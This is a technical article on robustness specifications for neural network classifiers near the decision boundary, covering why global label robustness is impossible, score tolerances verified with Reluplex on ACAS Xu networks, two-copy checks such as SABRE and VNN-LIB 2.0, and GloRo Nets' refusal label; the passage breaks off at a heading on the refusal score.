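# Robustness specifications for classifier inputs near the decision boundary: score tolerances, confidence thresholds and refusal rules

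## Why a classifier cannot keep the same label for every pair of nearby inputs

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into cats and dogs or sensor readings into faults and normal operation. Many current classifiers are neural networks, which learn to do this from labelled examples. A small, carefully chosen change to an input can make such a network switch its answer, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task* (Turnbull and Čevora, 2023) reproduces a well-known case in which adding faint noise to a photograph of a pig makes a vision system classify it as an airliner.

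A robustness specification states precisely how a classifier's output may change when its input changes slightly. A verification tool can then try to prove that the classifier satisfies the specification, or find an input that breaks it. The simplest specification requires nearby inputs to get the same label. This is a sensible requirement for one chosen input, and most verification work uses it that way. But almost no classifier can meet it for all inputs at once, whether or not it is a neural network. A classifier that uses two labels has to switch from one to the other somewhere, and inputs on either side of the switch can be very close together yet get different labels.

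### Scores, margin and softmax confidence

For each input $x$ a classifier computes one number per class, the score of that class (many papers say logit). Write $s_i(x)$ for the score of class $i$. The class with the highest score is the label, and the margin is its lead over the best of the other classes:

$$\mathrm{label}(x)=\arg\max_i s_i(x),\qquad \mathrm{margin}(x)=s_{c}(x)-\max_{j\neq c}s_j(x)\ \text{ with } c=\mathrm{label}(x)$$

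The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score, so the margin there is zero. Scores can be any real numbers. To turn them into probabilities, networks usually apply the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum. The largest of the resulting probabilities is the softmax confidence:

$$\mathrm{conf}(x)=\max_i \frac{e^{s_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{s_j(x)}}$$

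With two classes, the softmax confidence depends only on the margin and equals $1/(1+e^{-\mathrm{margin}(x)})$. With more classes, it also depends on the other scores. A margin of 1 gives a confidence of 0.73 with two classes, but 0.23 with ten classes if the nine losing classes tie.

The word "confidence" on its own is ambiguous in this literature. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, use it for the raw score of a class, while Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, define "class confidence" as the margin.

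A classifier small enough to check by hand has one real input $x$ and two classes, A with score $x$ and B with score 0. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber et al., 2026) uses it as a counterexample in a proof. The label is A for $x\ge 0$ (A wins the tie) and B for $x<0$. The boundary is at 0, the margin is $|x|$, and the softmax confidence is $1/(1+e^{-|x|})$, which is 0.50 at the boundary, 0.60 at a distance of 0.4, 0.73 at a distance of 1 and 0.88 at a distance of 2.

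### Local and global robustness

Fix an input $x_0$ and a perturbation radius $r$, the largest input change that the specification covers. A classifier is locally robust at $x_0$ if every input within $r$ gets the label of $x_0$:

$$\forall x:\ \|x-x_0\|\le r\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{label}(x)=\mathrm{label}(x_0)$$

The double bars stand for a distance between inputs. For images, a common choice is the largest change to any single pixel. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) distinguishes verification from certification. Verification determines whether the property holds for a given radius. Certification returns some radius for which the property provably holds at a given input.

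For the example classifier with $r=0.4$, the input 2 passes because everything from 1.6 to 2.4 gets label A. The input 0.3 fails because its neighbourhood runs from −0.1 to 0.7 and crosses the boundary. In general, an input passes if it is at least 0.4 or below −0.4.

The global version drops the fixed input and quantifies over pairs:

$$\forall x,x':\ \|x-x'\|\le r\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{label}(x)=\mathrm{label}(x')$$

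This amounts to local robustness at every point with one shared radius. With $r=0.4$, the example classifier violates it at every pair of inputs that straddles zero and is at most 0.4 apart, such as 0.1 and −0.2, or 0 and −0.4. These failures seem fairly harmless. Going from 0.1 to −0.2 changes the score of A by 0.3 and leaves the score of B unchanged. The two margins in a failing pair add up to the distance between the inputs, which is at most 0.4, so neither input has a softmax confidence above 0.60. A smaller radius only moves the failures closer to zero. With $r=0.04$, the pair 0.01 and −0.02 still fails.

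### The chain of steps

No cleverer classifier could do better. Suppose a classifier obeys the global rule for some $r>0$ and also uses two labels, so that some input $a$ gets label A and some input $b$ gets label B. Suppose too that every point on the straight line from $a$ to $b$ is a possible input. Cut that line into $n$ equal steps, with $n$ at least $\|a-b\|/r$, and call the points $x_0=a,\ x_1,\ \dots,\ x_n=b$. Each step has length at most $r$, so the rule forces both ends of each step to share a label:

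$$\mathrm{A}=\mathrm{label}(x_0)=\mathrm{label}(x_1)=\dots=\mathrm{label}(x_n)=\mathrm{B}$$

That is a contradiction, so either the classifier breaks the rule or it gives every input the same label. In the example, the walk from 2 to −2 takes ten steps of 0.4, and the label changes only on the step from 0 to −0.4.

The proof does not depend on the classifier's scores, architecture or training, or on whether its labels are correct, so even a perfect classifier must give different labels to some pair of nearby inputs. The result holds for any positive $r$, since a smaller radius only requires a longer chain. The chain does not have to follow a straight line, because any two points in a connected region can be joined by such a chain.

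Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove the same result for classifiers with real-valued features. They also prove a stronger one, that there is always a single input at which local robustness fails for every positive radius. One such input is the point on the line from $a$ to $b$ where the label first stops being A, because every neighbourhood of that point contains both inputs labelled A and inputs with another label. In the example classifier, this point is 0.

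In Turnbull and Čevora's topological argument, a stable classifier is a continuous map from inputs to a discrete set of labels. Such a map is constant on any connected space, so a classifier that assigns more than one label on a connected input space must have unstable points. They say these points need not matter if they fill so little of the space that a randomly picked input is unlikely to be one. I think they are right about accidental perturbations, but that their argument is much less reassuring when an adversary picks the input.

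The one exception is a classifier whose top two classes tie over a whole strip of inputs. If a tie counts as agreement with either class, a wide enough strip can keep the two labels apart. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) dismisses this case as a property of "very artificial functions", since ordinary training does not produce wide regions of exact ties. But a designer can build such a strip on purpose, and a refusal label does roughly that.

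### Input spaces made of islands

The chain breaks if the possible inputs form separate groups more than $r$ apart, because no step of length $r$ leads from one group to another. The classifier can then give each group its own label. If the example classifier receives only inputs with $|x|\ge 0.3$, the gap between the two halves is 0.6. With $r=0.4$, the global rule holds because no two inputs within that distance lie on opposite sides of the gap. With $r=0.6$, the rule fails again because 0.3 and −0.3 are exactly 0.6 apart and have different labels.

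Categorical features naturally divide the input space into islands. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) sets the distance between two different values of a categorical feature to 1, so any radius below 1 keeps that feature fixed. The paper describes two earlier verification methods that rely on this. Both split the input space by its categorical features and compare only inputs within the same part. The chain argument still applies inside each part, so the continuous features can never change the class by themselves. If a loan classifier were split by employment status, for example, income could not affect the decision among applicants with the same status. The methods also never compare inputs in different parts, even when their continuous features are almost identical. Athavale and colleagues conclude that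 these methods suit fairness checks, which test a categorical attribute such as gender, but not robustness.

Digital inputs are separated by gaps, since a pixel with 256 brightness levels cannot take a value between two of them. These gaps help only while $r$ is smaller than one level, in which case the rule compares each image only with itself. Izza and Marques-Silva note that their negative results apply again once the radius reaches one discretisation step. For purely categorical inputs, where distance is the number of features that differ, the results apply again at a radius of 1.

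### What tests at chosen points miss

Researchers still regularly report networks as robust because they check local robustness only at a finite list of test points, which can easily include none near the boundary. The example classifier passes at −2, −1, 1 and 2 with $r=0.4$. If the inputs are spread evenly between −3 and 3, the band of failing inputs covers 0.8 of 6 units, about 13 percent, and a test at ten random points misses it about 24 percent of the time.

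Izza and Marques-Silva fit a linear classifier to five one-dimensional training points, with 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0 and 0.7 and 1.0 in class 1. The classifier labels all five correctly and has its boundary at about 0.6946. It is locally robust at every training point for any radius below 0.0054, the distance from the boundary to 0.7. Checking only those points would therefore miss that the classifier is not robust at the boundary for any positive radius.

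From this they conclude that every finding of local robustness is wrong, including those from VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, which picks its test points at random from existing datasets. That goes too far. A proof of local robustness at $x_0$ remains true whatever happens elsewhere, and it is a mistake to read it as a statement about the whole classifier. Their claim that nobody can certify robustness similarly depends on a definition that requires a guarantee to be available for any input. If certification means returning a radius for each input, as in *Lipschitz Thinking*, the problem occurs only on the boundary itself, where the only valid radius is zero.

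The narrower complaint is still valid, and others make it too. Katz and colleagues observe that a result at one point need not hold at unchecked points. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen add that image spaces have far too many dimensions for any finite set of neighbourhoods to cover, and that existing tools take a noticeable time to check each neighbourhood.

A useful classifier can still be locally robust at many points. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that two locally robust points with different labels must lie more than $2r$ apart. Otherwise, their midpoint would be within $r$ of both and would need both labels. So when examples of different classes in a dataset are more than $2r$ apart, the geometry does not rule out local robustness at every example, although it must fail at inputs between them.

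A user learns very little from a violation at a borderline input. The example classifier fails at 0.3 with $r=0.4$, but this does not show a defect, since its boundary has to be somewhere. Katz and colleagues note that an input deep inside a class should have a large radius, while even a tiny radius may be acceptable for an input near the boundary. Whoever writes a local robustness specification therefore has to choose a separate radius for each test point.

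Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, show what this does to published averages. For two-class logistic regression, a family that includes the example classifier, they derive the exact radius of robustness of a correctly labelled input:

$$r(x)=-\frac{1}{\|\beta\|}\log\!\left(e^{\ell(x)}-1\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is the difference between the weights of the two classes and $\ell(x)$ is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. In the example, $\|\beta\|=1$ and $\ell(x)=\log(1+e^{-|x|})$, so the radius is $|x|$. The same classifier therefore has an average radius of 2.5 over the test points 2 and 3, but 0.15 over 0.1 and 0.2. Giraudon and colleagues propose dividing each radius by $-\log(e^{\ell(x)}-1)$, which grows as the input gets easier. In the example, this quotient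 is 1 at every correctly labelled input off the boundary, so its average over such inputs does not depend on the sample. For deep networks, they claim only an approximate version of this relation.

Another option is to set the radii from the data. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, call a single radius for all inputs artificial and argue that the protected region should be larger in some parts of the data than in others. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes measuring the distance from each training example to the nearest example with a different label, and requiring the label to stay the same within a fixed fraction $c$ of that distance. If $c$ is at most one half, the protected regions of different classes do not overlap.

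This recipe works rather well on the five training points above. The closest examples of different classes are 0.4 and 0.7. With $c=0.4$, each gets a radius of 0.12, so the classifier should predict class 0 up to 0.52 and class 1 from 0.58. Any boundary between 0.52 and 0.58 would pass. The trained boundary at 0.6946 fails, and reasonably so, because it is very close to the training example at 0.7. But the recipe assigns radii only to labelled examples, so it gives no guarantee for an input that arrives later without a label.

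### Stable labels, stable scores and correct labels

The guarantees so far require only that the label stay the same. A guarantee can instead limit how much the scores change, and neither kind implies the other. When the input changes from 0.1 to −0.2, the example classifier's scores change only slightly, but its label flips. Multiplying the score of A by 100 changes no labels, so the input 2 is still locally robust for $r=0.4$, but within that radius the score of A now ranges from 160 to 240.

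*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021) compares the label rule with two score rules. "Standard robustness" sets a fixed limit on how much the outputs may change within the radius. "Lipschitz robustness" limits the change to a constant times the size of the perturbation, which is stricter because a very small perturbation may then change the outputs only very slightly.

Stability does not guarantee correctness. A classifier that always answers A is perfectly stable but useless, as *Beyond Robustness* (2021) points out, so the paper reserves the word "robust" for inputs at which the classifier is both stable and right. Correctness also raises the question of what to compare the perturbed input's label with, and *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) distinguishes three answers. The prediction-change definition uses the classifier's own label for the original input,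 the corrupted-instance definition uses the true class of the original, and the error-region definition uses the true class of the perturbed input.

The three differ when the true boundary is nearby. In the table, the example classifier always switches labels at 0, while the true classes switch at either 0 or 0.3, with A on the upper side.

| True boundary | Input change | Classifier's labels | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
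|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 to −0.2 | A, then B | violation | violation | no violation |
| 0.3 | 0.5 to 0.2 | A, then A | no violation | no violation | violation |
| 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.1 | A, then A | no violation | violation | violation |

In the top row, the classifier changes its label because the true class has changed, and both labels are correct. Under the definition in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025), a perturbation that changes the true class is not adversarial. In the middle row, the classifier keeps the same label when it should change it.

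The error-region definition seems closest to what a user wants, but it is hard to apply. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) sets it aside because true labels for perturbed inputs are usually unavailable. Verification tools mostly prove that the prediction does not change, which requires only the network. The prediction-change and error-region definitions agree when the original label is correct and the perturbation is too small to alter the true class. Near the boundary, even a small perturbation may alter the true class, so the two definitions may disagree.

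### Two families of repair

The global rule needs to be weakened. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) describes a counterexample to robustness as an input that meets three constraints: it belongs to a set of admissible inputs, it is close enough to the original, and the classifier's behaviour on it differs in some specified way. Changing the distance constraint does not help, because the chain argument works for every positive radius, so the rule has to be weakened by changing the admissible inputs or the specified difference in behaviour.

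Some repairs to the specification change what must stay stable between nearby inputs. With a score tolerance $t$, the label may change near the boundary as long as no class score moves by more than $t$. With a refusal label $\bot$, the classifier can decline to choose a class for inputs near the boundary, and only a switch from one real class to another counts as a violation. Other repairs still require identical labels, but only for inputs whose margin is at least a threshold $m$, whose softmax confidence exceeds a threshold $\tau$, or that people do not find ambiguous.

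In the example classifier with $r=0.4$, no score in a failing pair moves by more than 0.4 and no margin exceeds 0.4, so a modest tolerance or a modest threshold is enough to stop every such pair from counting as a failure. It is just as easy to set either one too high. A tolerance as large as the full range of the scores permits any behaviour, and a threshold that no input reaches leaves nothing to check. Similarly, Leino and colleagues say that a model that answers $\bot$ to every input trivially satisfies their own definition.

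## Collision avoidance networks: a limit on score changes

The score tolerance comes from work on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues examined an early prototype that replaces a lookup table of more than 2 GB with 45 small neural networks, which together need less than 3 MB. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot rule out a bad answer at an input they did not cover.

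Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The advisory with the lowest score is the best. Classifiers usually treat the highest score as the best, but flipping the sign of every score restores that convention without affecting the size of any score change.

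Such a network is hard to verify because it has 300 hidden nodes. Each is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on a positive value unchanged and replaces a negative value with zero. If the case that applies at every ReLU were known, the network would reduce to linear equations, which are easy to solve. But 300 ReLUs have $2^{300}$ combinations of cases. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, delays choosing between cases. It starts from a solution to the linear part of the problem that may violate some ReLUs, then repairs the violations one by one. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repairing that ReLU five times. It also derives bounds on the nodes, which often show that a ReLU can be in only one case. After splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs, Reluplex could often use these bounds to determine the case for all the others.

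The user gives Reluplex the negation of the desired property. A solution is a counterexample, and if no solution exists, the property holds. A report that no solution exists is not quite a mathematical proof, because Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic and its safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee a correct result.

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check whether one network's advisory stays the same around five inputs, at radii from 0.01 to 0.1. Three inputs passed at every radius. For the other two, the largest radius at which the advisory stays the same is between 0.025 and 0.05. Those two would fail if the same radius of 0.05 were required for every input, but they might simply be close to a boundary between advisories.

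### The global and local rules

The same paper contains a first version of a rule that avoids this problem. Katz and colleagues develop it in their second paper of 2017. Take a region $D$ of the input space, a radius $r$ and a score tolerance $t$. The global rule requires that

$$\forall x,x'\in D:\ \|x-x'\|\le r\ \Rightarrow\ |s_i(x)-s_i(x')|<t\ \text{ for every class } i$$

The label is no longer part of the rule, so the label may change at a boundary. One check covers every pair of inputs in the region, and the user chooses $r$ and $t$ only once.

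The local rule fixes one of the two inputs:

$$\forall x:\ \|x-x_0\|\le r\ \Rightarrow\ |s_i(x)-s_i(x_0)|<t\ \text{ for every class } i$$

Katz and colleagues find the global rule more attractive but recommend the local one for now, because they could not check the global rule on networks of a useful size. They consider the local rule better than requiring nearby inputs to have the same label, since it makes sense even at an input close to a boundary. It might also allow the same $r$ and $t$ for all tested inputs, which would save much of the manual work. They leave open how to choose the inputs and the values of $r$ and $t$.

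The local rule covers only the neighbourhoods of the chosen test points, and even there it is a little looser than the global rule. It compares each input only with $x_0$, so the scores of two inputs on opposite sides of $x_0$ can differ by almost $2t$.

### Why the global check needs two copies of the network

For the local rule, the scores of $x_0$ are known numbers. The verifier needs one copy of the network and searches for an input $x$ within $r$ of $x_0$ at which some score differs from its known value by at least $t$.

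For the global rule, neither input is known in advance. Katz and colleagues therefore put two identical copies of the network side by side, with $x$ as the input of the first and $x'$ as the input of the second. They add linear constraints that keep $x$ and $x'$ within $r$ of each other. Reluplex then searches for a pair at which

$$|s_i(x)-s_i(x')|\ge t\ \text{ for at least one class } i$$

Using two copies of the network roughly doubles the number of variables and ReLUs. In the worst case, it squares the number of combinations of cases to check, from $2^{300}$ for one ACAS Xu network to $2^{600}$ for two copies, which have 600 ReLUs in total.

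Verification also takes more computation when the region is larger. In a small neighbourhood of $x_0$, most nodes vary little, and Reluplex can show that many ReLUs stay in one case throughout. Over a large region, more ReLUs can be in either case, so Reluplex has to split more often. In 2017, it could check local rules on networks with several hundred nodes but the global rule only on networks with a few dozen. The ACAS Xu networks, for which the global rule was meant, were too large. Sampling pairs of inputs takes less computation and gives an estimate of how often the tolerance holds, but it cannot prove that the tolerance always holds.

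*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) shows how to give the two-copy problem to an ordinary verifier. A hyperproperty is a property that relates several runs of the same program, as the global rule does. Boetius and Leue build a larger network from four parts. The first takes an input and a shift of at most $r$ in each coordinate, and produces the pair $x$ and $x'$. Two copies of the classifier compute the scores, and the last part outputs $t$ minus the largest score difference. The scores stay within the tolerance exactly when the larger network's output is never negative. The construction is exact because minima, maxima and absolute values can be built from ReLUs. But it does not reduce the computation added by the second copy, and the paper leaves experiments to future work.

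### Results at five inputs

Katz and colleagues tested the local tolerance at five arbitrary inputs of one ACAS Xu network, with $r=0.018$ and three values of $t$. The times are for a single machine.

| Input | $t=0.01$ | $t=0.02$ | $t=0.03$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fails (5 s) | fails (7,548 s) | holds (38,161 s) |
| 2 | holds (1,272 s) | holds (989 s) | holds (747 s) |
| 3 | holds (460 s) | holds (480 s) | holds (400 s) |
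| 4 | fails (17 s) | holds (774 s) | holds (512 s) |
| 5 | holds (1,479 s) | holds (1,115 s) | holds (934 s) |

Input 1 passes only at 0.03, so within a radius of 0.018 around it, some score changes by at least 0.02 but none by 0.03 or more. The largest change is between 0.01 and 0.02 around input 4, and below 0.01 around the other three inputs.

At input 1, Reluplex found a violation of the smallest tolerance in five seconds but needed more than ten hours to prove that the largest one holds. It seems quick to find a clear violation and fairly quick to prove a tolerance well above the true change, while a tolerance close to the true change seems to take longest. Running five machines in parallel cut the ten-hour proof to two and a half hours, which is still a lot of computing for one input of a network with 300 ReLUs.

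A failure in this table means that a score moved by more than the tolerance. This can happen without changing the advisory, if the advisory stays far ahead of the others. What the results imply for the advisory depends on how the tolerance compares with the margin.

### When a score tolerance fixes the label

Suppose the rule holds for $r$ and $t$. Let $c$ be the label of $x$, let $j$ be any other class, and let $x'$ be within $r$ of $x$. In the worst case, the score of $c$ falls by almost $t$ while the score of $j$ rises by almost $t$:

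$$s_c(x')-s_j(x')>\bigl(s_c(x)-t\bigr)-\bigl(s_j(x)+t\bigr)\ge\mathrm{margin}(x)-2t$$

If the margin of $x$ is at least $2t$, the right-hand side is zero or more. Class $c$ still has the highest score at $x'$, so the label is the same. If the margin is smaller than $2t$, the rule allows the label to change but does not require it to.

The same argument works for the local rule at $x_0$. The ACAS Xu network's advisory cannot change within a radius of 0.018 around input 1 if its margin there is at least 0.06. For inputs 2, 3 and 5, a margin of 0.02 is enough. Katz and colleagues do not give the margins, so we cannot tell from their table alone whether any of the five advisories is stable.

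A slightly stronger statement holds for pairs that do get different labels. Let $x$ have label A and $x'$ have label B. The margin of $x$ is at most $s_A(x)-s_B(x)$, and the margin of $x'$ is at most $s_B(x')-s_A(x')$. Adding the two and rearranging gives

$$\mathrm{margin}(x)+\mathrm{margin}(x')\le\bigl(s_A(x)-s_A(x')\bigr)+\bigl(s_B(x')-s_B(x)\bigr)<2t$$

So if the two inputs have different labels, at least one of them has a margin below $t$. The label can change from a clear A to a narrow B, but never to a clear B.

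A limit on score changes suits a collision avoidance system quite well. The scores rank the advisories from best to worst, so a change of label between two inputs with small margins replaces one advisory with another that scores almost as well. However, the guarantee covers only one network at a time. The prototype uses the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation to select one of its 45 networks. When a change in either value selects a different network, all five scores can jump, and a tolerance that holds within every network does not limit that jump.

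### The example classifier with probabilities as scores

The rule also makes sense for softmax probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, making a tolerance easier to interpret. In the example classifier, the probability of A is $1/(1+e^{-x})$, and the probability of B is one minus that.

A step of $r=0.4$ changes the probabilities most when it is centered on the boundary, where the curve is steepest. Going from $-0.2$ to $0.2$ raises the probability of A from about 0.4502 to 0.5498, a change of about 0.0997, so the rule holds with $t=0.1$.

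The margin in probabilities is one less than twice the softmax confidence. It reaches $2t=0.2$ at a confidence of 0.6, so the label is stable at or above that confidence. These inputs are at least about 0.405 from the boundary. The true limit is 0.4, so the rule identifies almost every input with a stable label.

The same threshold works with any number of classes. If no probability changes by $t$ or more, a class with a probability of at least $0.5+t$ stays above 0.5 at every nearby input, so no other class can overtake it. But Reluplex cannot check the rule in this form because it accepts only linear constraints and ReLUs, and softmax uses exponentials.

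### The smallest possible tolerance

Unlike the equal-label rule, a score tolerance can always hold if the user accepts a large enough $t$. ReLU networks are continuous, so on a bounded region there is a suitable radius $r$ for every tolerance, however small. But a user who fixes $r$ first cannot make $t$ as small as they like.

The chain of steps between two inputs $a$ and $b$ shows why. If every score moves by less than $t$ on each of the $n$ steps, it moves by less than $nt$ in total, and therefore

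$$t>\frac{|s_i(a)-s_i(b)|}{n},\qquad n=\left\lceil\frac{\|a-b\|}{r}\right\rceil$$

In the example, the probability of A falls by 0.762, from 0.881 at the input 2 to 0.119 at $-2$. The fall spans ten steps of 0.4, so at least one step must change the probability by 0.0762 or more. This holds for every classifier with the same probabilities at 2 and $-2$. A classifier whose probability fell in a straight line would come close to this minimum. The example classifier's probability changes by up to 0.0997 over a step of 0.4 because its curve is steeper in the middle.

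A user who wants $t=0.05$ at $r=0.4$ therefore has to accept a classifier that is less confident at 2 or $-2$. The user could instead choose a smaller radius, such as $r=0.04$, where no probability in the example changes by more than about 0.01.

A single Lipschitz bound gives a tolerance for every radius. If no score changes by more than $K$ per unit of input change, no score changes by more than $Kr$ within radius $r$, so the rule holds for every $t$ above $Kr$. The probabilities in the example have $K=0.25$, the slope of the curve at the boundary. For $r=0.4$, this gives $Kr=0.1$, close to the exact value of 0.0997.

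The converse does not hold, because a classifier that satisfies the rule with $r=0.4$ and $t=0.1$ may still change a probability by 0.09 over a distance of 0.001, which would require a Lipschitz bound of at least 90. In the formalism of Boetius and Leue, the tolerance and the Lipschitz bound are both conditions on pairs of inputs, but checking the Lipschitz bound requires comparing the score change with the distance between the inputs.

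### Does score stability capture robustness?

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object that score stability "cannot capture the desired robustness property for classifiers", because users want to know whether the label changes. Taken literally, this objection goes too far. A score tolerance of $t$ proves that the label is stable at every input with a margin of at least $2t$, which is an instance of their own proposed rule that labels must be stable above a margin threshold $m$.

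They are right that the tolerance can be a poor guide to where labels change, since $2t$ may be much larger than the smallest margin that keeps the label stable. The table compares three ways of writing the example classifier's scores, all of which give every input the same label and the same softmax confidence. For $r=0.4$, the last two columns give the distance from the boundary at which the $2t$ argument guarantees a stable label and the distance at which the label actually becomes stable.

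| Scores of A and B | Largest change | Guaranteed from | Stable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ and 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| $11x$ and $10x$ | 4.4 | 8.8 | 0.4 |
| softmax probabilities | 0.0997 | 0.404 | 0.4 |

In the first row, the guarantee is too cautious by a factor of two, because the derivation allows both scores to change but B's score never does. In the second row, both scores contain an extra $10x$, which changes no label or margin but requires a tolerance eleven times as large. If the inputs lie between $-3$ and 3, the rule then guarantees no labels.

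So the rule can fail badly for a classifier whose labels are reasonable, because it limits the change in each score separately, while the label depends only on the differences between scores. If the rule limited the change in each difference $s_i-s_j$ to less than $t$, the label would be stable at margins of $t$ or more, and the second row would give the same result as the first. This rule would still be linear in the scores, so Reluplex could check it with the same two copies. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen instead search directly for the smallest margin at which labels are stable.

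The objection is weaker when the scores themselves matter. If another program uses the ACAS Xu scores, for example to weigh collision risk against other goals, a sudden jump in a score is a problem even when the best advisory stays the same.

### Larger networks in 2026

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) presents SABRE, a verifier that makes the two-copy check possible on much larger networks. SABRE checks one class at a time, testing whether that class's score differs by at most $t$ between any two inputs in a rectangular region that differ by at most $r$ in each coordinate. The full rule therefore takes one check per class.

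SABRE still compares two copies, but it also tracks the difference between each node and its twin in the other copy, which makes the bounds much tighter. For example, a node might take values between 0 and 10 over the region but change by at most 0.5 when the input changes by $r$. A verifier that bounds the two copies separately has to allow for a difference of 10 at that node, and the error grows in later layers. If it bounds the difference directly, it can start from $r$ at the inputs and calculate a limit layer by layer.

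These limits are safe but usually too wide. RaVeN, an earlier verifier, stops there, so it can report a possible violation where none exists. When this happens, SABRE divides the problem in two. It picks a node and separates the pairs whose difference at that node is positive from those whose difference is negative. The limits can be tighter in each half, and SABRE keeps splitting until it has verified every part, found a real counterexample or run out of time. Most verifiers of this type, known as branch-and-bound methods, split on whether a single ReLU is active. In a tiny example network from Fukuda and colleagues, a split on one ReLU leaves the output difference between $-0.15$ and $0.15$, while a split on the difference between twins narrows it to between $-0.067$ and $0.15$.

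They tested SABRE on 817 problems, which cover ACAS Xu and networks for handwritten digits (MNIST, one ordinary and one convolutional), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB). SABRE runs RaVeN first, so the table lists separately what the splitting added.

| Network | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by splitting | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 47% |
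| MNIST, ordinary | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 54% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 32% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 21% |
| GTSRB | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 36% |

The ACAS Xu results are the most impressive. The region is the original benchmark's range of operating conditions, the radius is 0.1, and the time limit is seven minutes. Reluplex could not handle the global rule on these networks. SABRE also did far better on them than two comparison methods that split on single ReLUs, which solved only 12 and 9 additional problems.

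The image results are less global than the property's name suggests. Each problem covers only images in which every pixel differs from one starting image by at most 12/256 of the brightness range. The two compared images differ by at most 3/256 per pixel. A positive result therefore covers all such pairs in one small neighbourhood and leaves the rest of the image space unchecked.

SABRE left 498 of the 817 problems (about 61 percent) unsolved, so users do not learn whether the tolerance holds for these. More time would not always help, because SABRE never splits on single ReLUs, and some of its limits can stay too wide however often it splits on differences. On CIFAR-10, SABRE added 23 solved problems, fewer than the 28 and 31 added by the two comparison methods. The gap came from the smallest radius, 1/256, where SABRE added 5 and the others added 16 each. At 3/256, SABRE added 8 and the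 others added 4 each. Fukuda and colleagues explain that splitting on differences helps more when the differences are large, and that the CIFAR-10 network has unusually many ReLUs that can be either active or inactive.

### Writing the two-copy check as a standard query

Verifiers in the VNN-COMP competition read their problems in a common format, VNN-LIB. Version 1.0 could describe only one network with one input and one output, so anyone who wanted to compare two runs of a network first had to merge two copies into a single model file. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object that this prevents the verifier from reusing its results for one copy when it analyzes the other, and that the file it checks is no longer the file that people deploy.

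Version 2.0, from May 2026, can state the global score tolerance directly. A query may declare several networks and mark one as equal to another, and Roy and colleagues mention global robustness as a use for this. Let $x$ and $x'$ be the inputs of the two declared networks. The query first restricts both to the region $D$. It then asks for values that satisfy

$$-r\le x_k-x'_k\le r\ \text{ for every coordinate } k$$

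and, for at least one class $i$,

$$s_i(x)-s_i(x')\ge t\quad\text{or}\quad s_i(x')-s_i(x)\ge t$$

This requires only addition, subtraction, comparisons, "and" and "or", all of which the format provides. For an ACAS Xu network, the last condition joins ten inequalities with "or", two for each advisory. A solution is a pair of inputs that breaks the rule. The format has no exponential function, so a tolerance on softmax probabilities can be written only if the network outputs those probabilities.

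Version 2.0 also addresses the rounding problem that affects Reluplex. Many verifiers treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, although the deployed network computes with rounded ones. A query must now state which kind of number it uses, and anyone who chooses the type "real" accepts that the answer may be wrong for the deployed network.

A given verifier may not be able to answer the query, because the standard lets developers declare that their tool accepts only queries about a single network. They can then adopt the new format before they support its harder features. Roy and colleagues report that the teams behind several leading verifiers have committed to version 2.0 and that VNN-COMP 2026 will include benchmarks written in it.

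## GloRo Nets: refusing to answer near the boundary

A score tolerance proves that a label is stable only where the margin is at least $2t$, and the user has to make that comparison for every answer. Leino and colleagues build a similar comparison into the classifier itself. Their GloRo Nets (short for globally robust networks) have an extra output, the refusal label $\bot$. The network gives this label whenever the margin is too small to rule out a different label nearby. The rule they aim for is

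$$\forall x,x':\ \|x-x'\|\le r\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{label}(x)=\mathrm{label}(x')\ \text{ or }\ \mathrm{label}(x)=\bot\ \text{ or }\ \mathrm{label}(x')=\bot$$

A classifier can now change its answer from A to B without breaking the rule, provided a wide enough strip of refusals lies between them. Suppose the example classifier refuses every input from −0.2 to 0.2. On the walk from 2 to −2 in steps of 0.4, it answers A at 0.4, refuses at 0 and answers B at −0.4, and the rule allows both steps. The chain argument fails because it needs agreement to carry over from one step to the next. A agrees with $\bot$ and $\bot$ agrees with B, but A does not agree with B.

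The rule is equivalent to the symmetric confidence rule if refused inputs count as the ones without confidence.

### The refusal score

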